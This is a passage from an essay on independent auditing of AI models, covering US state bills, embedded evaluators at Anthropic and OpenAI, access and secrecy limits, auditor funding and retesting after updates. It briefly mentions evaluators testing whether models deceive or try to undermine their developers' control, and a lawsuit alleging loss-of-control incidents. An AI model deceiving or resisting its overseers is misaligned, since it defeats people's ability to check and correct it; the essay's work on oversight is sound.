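In the United States, state legislators have paid more attention to private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of AI developers. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm the model had done. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Neither version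 gave academics a right to examine anything.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it was still unclear how to fund the evaluators, how much they could see and whom they would report to.

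Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for having external evaluators work inside AI companies. External evaluators used to test the final version of a model shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They also would not show whether a company monitors the models its own staff use.

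In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

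Altman promised assessors access like an employee's, but OpenAI's terms allow less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

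According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support them. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits it worked under. This term is valuable because readers who know what the team couldn't see can judge how much to trust a clean report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right to welcome the pilot and to say it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

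| Rule or pledge | Who chooses the examiner | Access | May findings be published? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 (academic) | A regulator vets researchers who apply | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Yes, and they must be free to read | Nothing automatic, but the Commission can investigate and fine up to 6% of turnover |
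| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (government) | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission decides, within confidentiality rules | It can order changes or withdrawal, and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 813, 2025 text (private) | The developer, among licensed bodies | Set by the licensed body | No right for outside researchers | No certificate, so no special defence in court |
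| California AB 1405, 2025 text (private) | The company under audit | None guaranteed | No right for outside researchers | The bill dealt with misconduct by auditors |
| White House accord (private) | The company | Not specified | Not specified | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's pledge (private) | Anthropic | Like an employee's, for METR | METR will publish | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's pledge (private) | OpenAI | Limited to agreed questions and models | Yes, with limits on the evidence | OpenAI decides |

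Only the arrangement in the first row gives academics a right to ask their own questions. None of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic have named is a university, and the evaluators are mostly looking for models that deceive or resist their developers. Nobody in these programmes is studying whether chatbots give bad marriage advice.

A bad result can still have consequences outside these arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order changes that an invited evaluator can only recommend, but courts usually act only after harm has occurred.

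### Secrets and theft

Researchers can publish a system's error rate without revealing how to build it, although companies object that outside access would expose trade secrets. The Michigan researchers, for example, reported the sepsis alarm's failures without publishing Epic's formula. More detailed information is riskier to share. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor with certain internal calculations might be able to reconstruct a model's weights, so they want a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests. Such a procedure is better than letting the company refuse whatever it calls secret.

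Anthropic proposes that evaluators see the confidential material and publish their reasoned conclusions. That may be the only option for information that would help criminals, but readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator's answer, much as they would an oracle's. A second evaluator with the same access would help, provided the two work separately.

Theft is a more serious objection for powerful models, because a thief could remove the safeguards. But auditors don't need to take the model away. They can send their tests to the company's computers and receive only the results, or develop a test on a mock model and have the company run it on the real one. They can also work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of secure remote testing by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it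 involved only small models that weren't in public use.

The risk is real. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its computers. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. This risk should be compared with the risk from the AI company's own employees, which Casper and colleagues think may be greater for some secrets because competitors regularly recruit those employees.

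### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors found only 7% of factories over the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. In their experiment, the researchers chose auditors at random for some factories, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

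The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. But regulators could copy all of them for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors from an approved list.

The present arrangements are far from this. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is often considered a threat to the firm's independence. Accenture earns around $70 billion a year, so Anthropic is unlikely to come near that limit. The joint business is the larger problem, because a harsh report could damage it.

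Separate funding only partly frees evaluators from depending on AI companies. METR announced commitments of about $71 million in August 2026, but it still needs companies to give it access. An evaluator may soften a report to be invited back, even if nobody asks it to. Employees may also hesitate to help evaluators. OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, and CNBC reports that two of them say they were fired because of their contacts with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A legal right of access, with protection for employees who answer an auditor's questions, would address both problems better than more money would.

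### Can universities do the work?

Universities have less computing power than AI companies, and fewer people who know how to examine the largest models. But for many studies, computing isn't the main cost. Putting 3,000 medical questions to a chatbot costs £30 at a penny each, while checking the answers takes 500 hours if a doctor needs ten minutes for each one. University hospitals already have the doctors, and often have records that would make some of the checking unnecessary.

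The objection is much stronger for white-box studies of the largest models. Even the cheapest audit Brundage and colleagues describe would be a large expense for one university team. They want developers to supply the computing and tools. A lead auditor could also bring in university specialists for part of the work. A company that supplies the computers must not be able to watch the tests, or it could prepare its model for them. Staff are harder to find, because the companies and the new evaluators want to hire the same people. Academics have fewer resources than the companies but can study questions the companies have no reason to fund.

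### When the model changes

A company may replace a model within days of an audit. Even if the weights stay the same, new instructions, filters or tools can change the answers. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to lapse when the company makes an important change. They also want computers to monitor fast-changing features continuously, and people to re-examine slower-changing ones, such as management, once or twice a year.

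Much of the repeat testing can be cheap. Suppose an auditor keeps 1,000 triage cases secret and runs them again after every update. If the update changes one answer in 200, the chance that none of her cases changes is

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

so she will almost certainly notice. She doesn't need to know the right answers for this, and a doctor then has to look only at the few cases that changed. But if the update affects one patient in 10,000, she has only about a 10% chance of seeing any difference. With the 500,000 visits in escrow, she would expect to find about 50.

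This works only if the company announces its updates and keeps the old version available for comparison. Longpre and colleagues say outside researchers often need this and seldom get it. A chatbot's answers vary even without an update, so she would also have to ask each version the same question several times.
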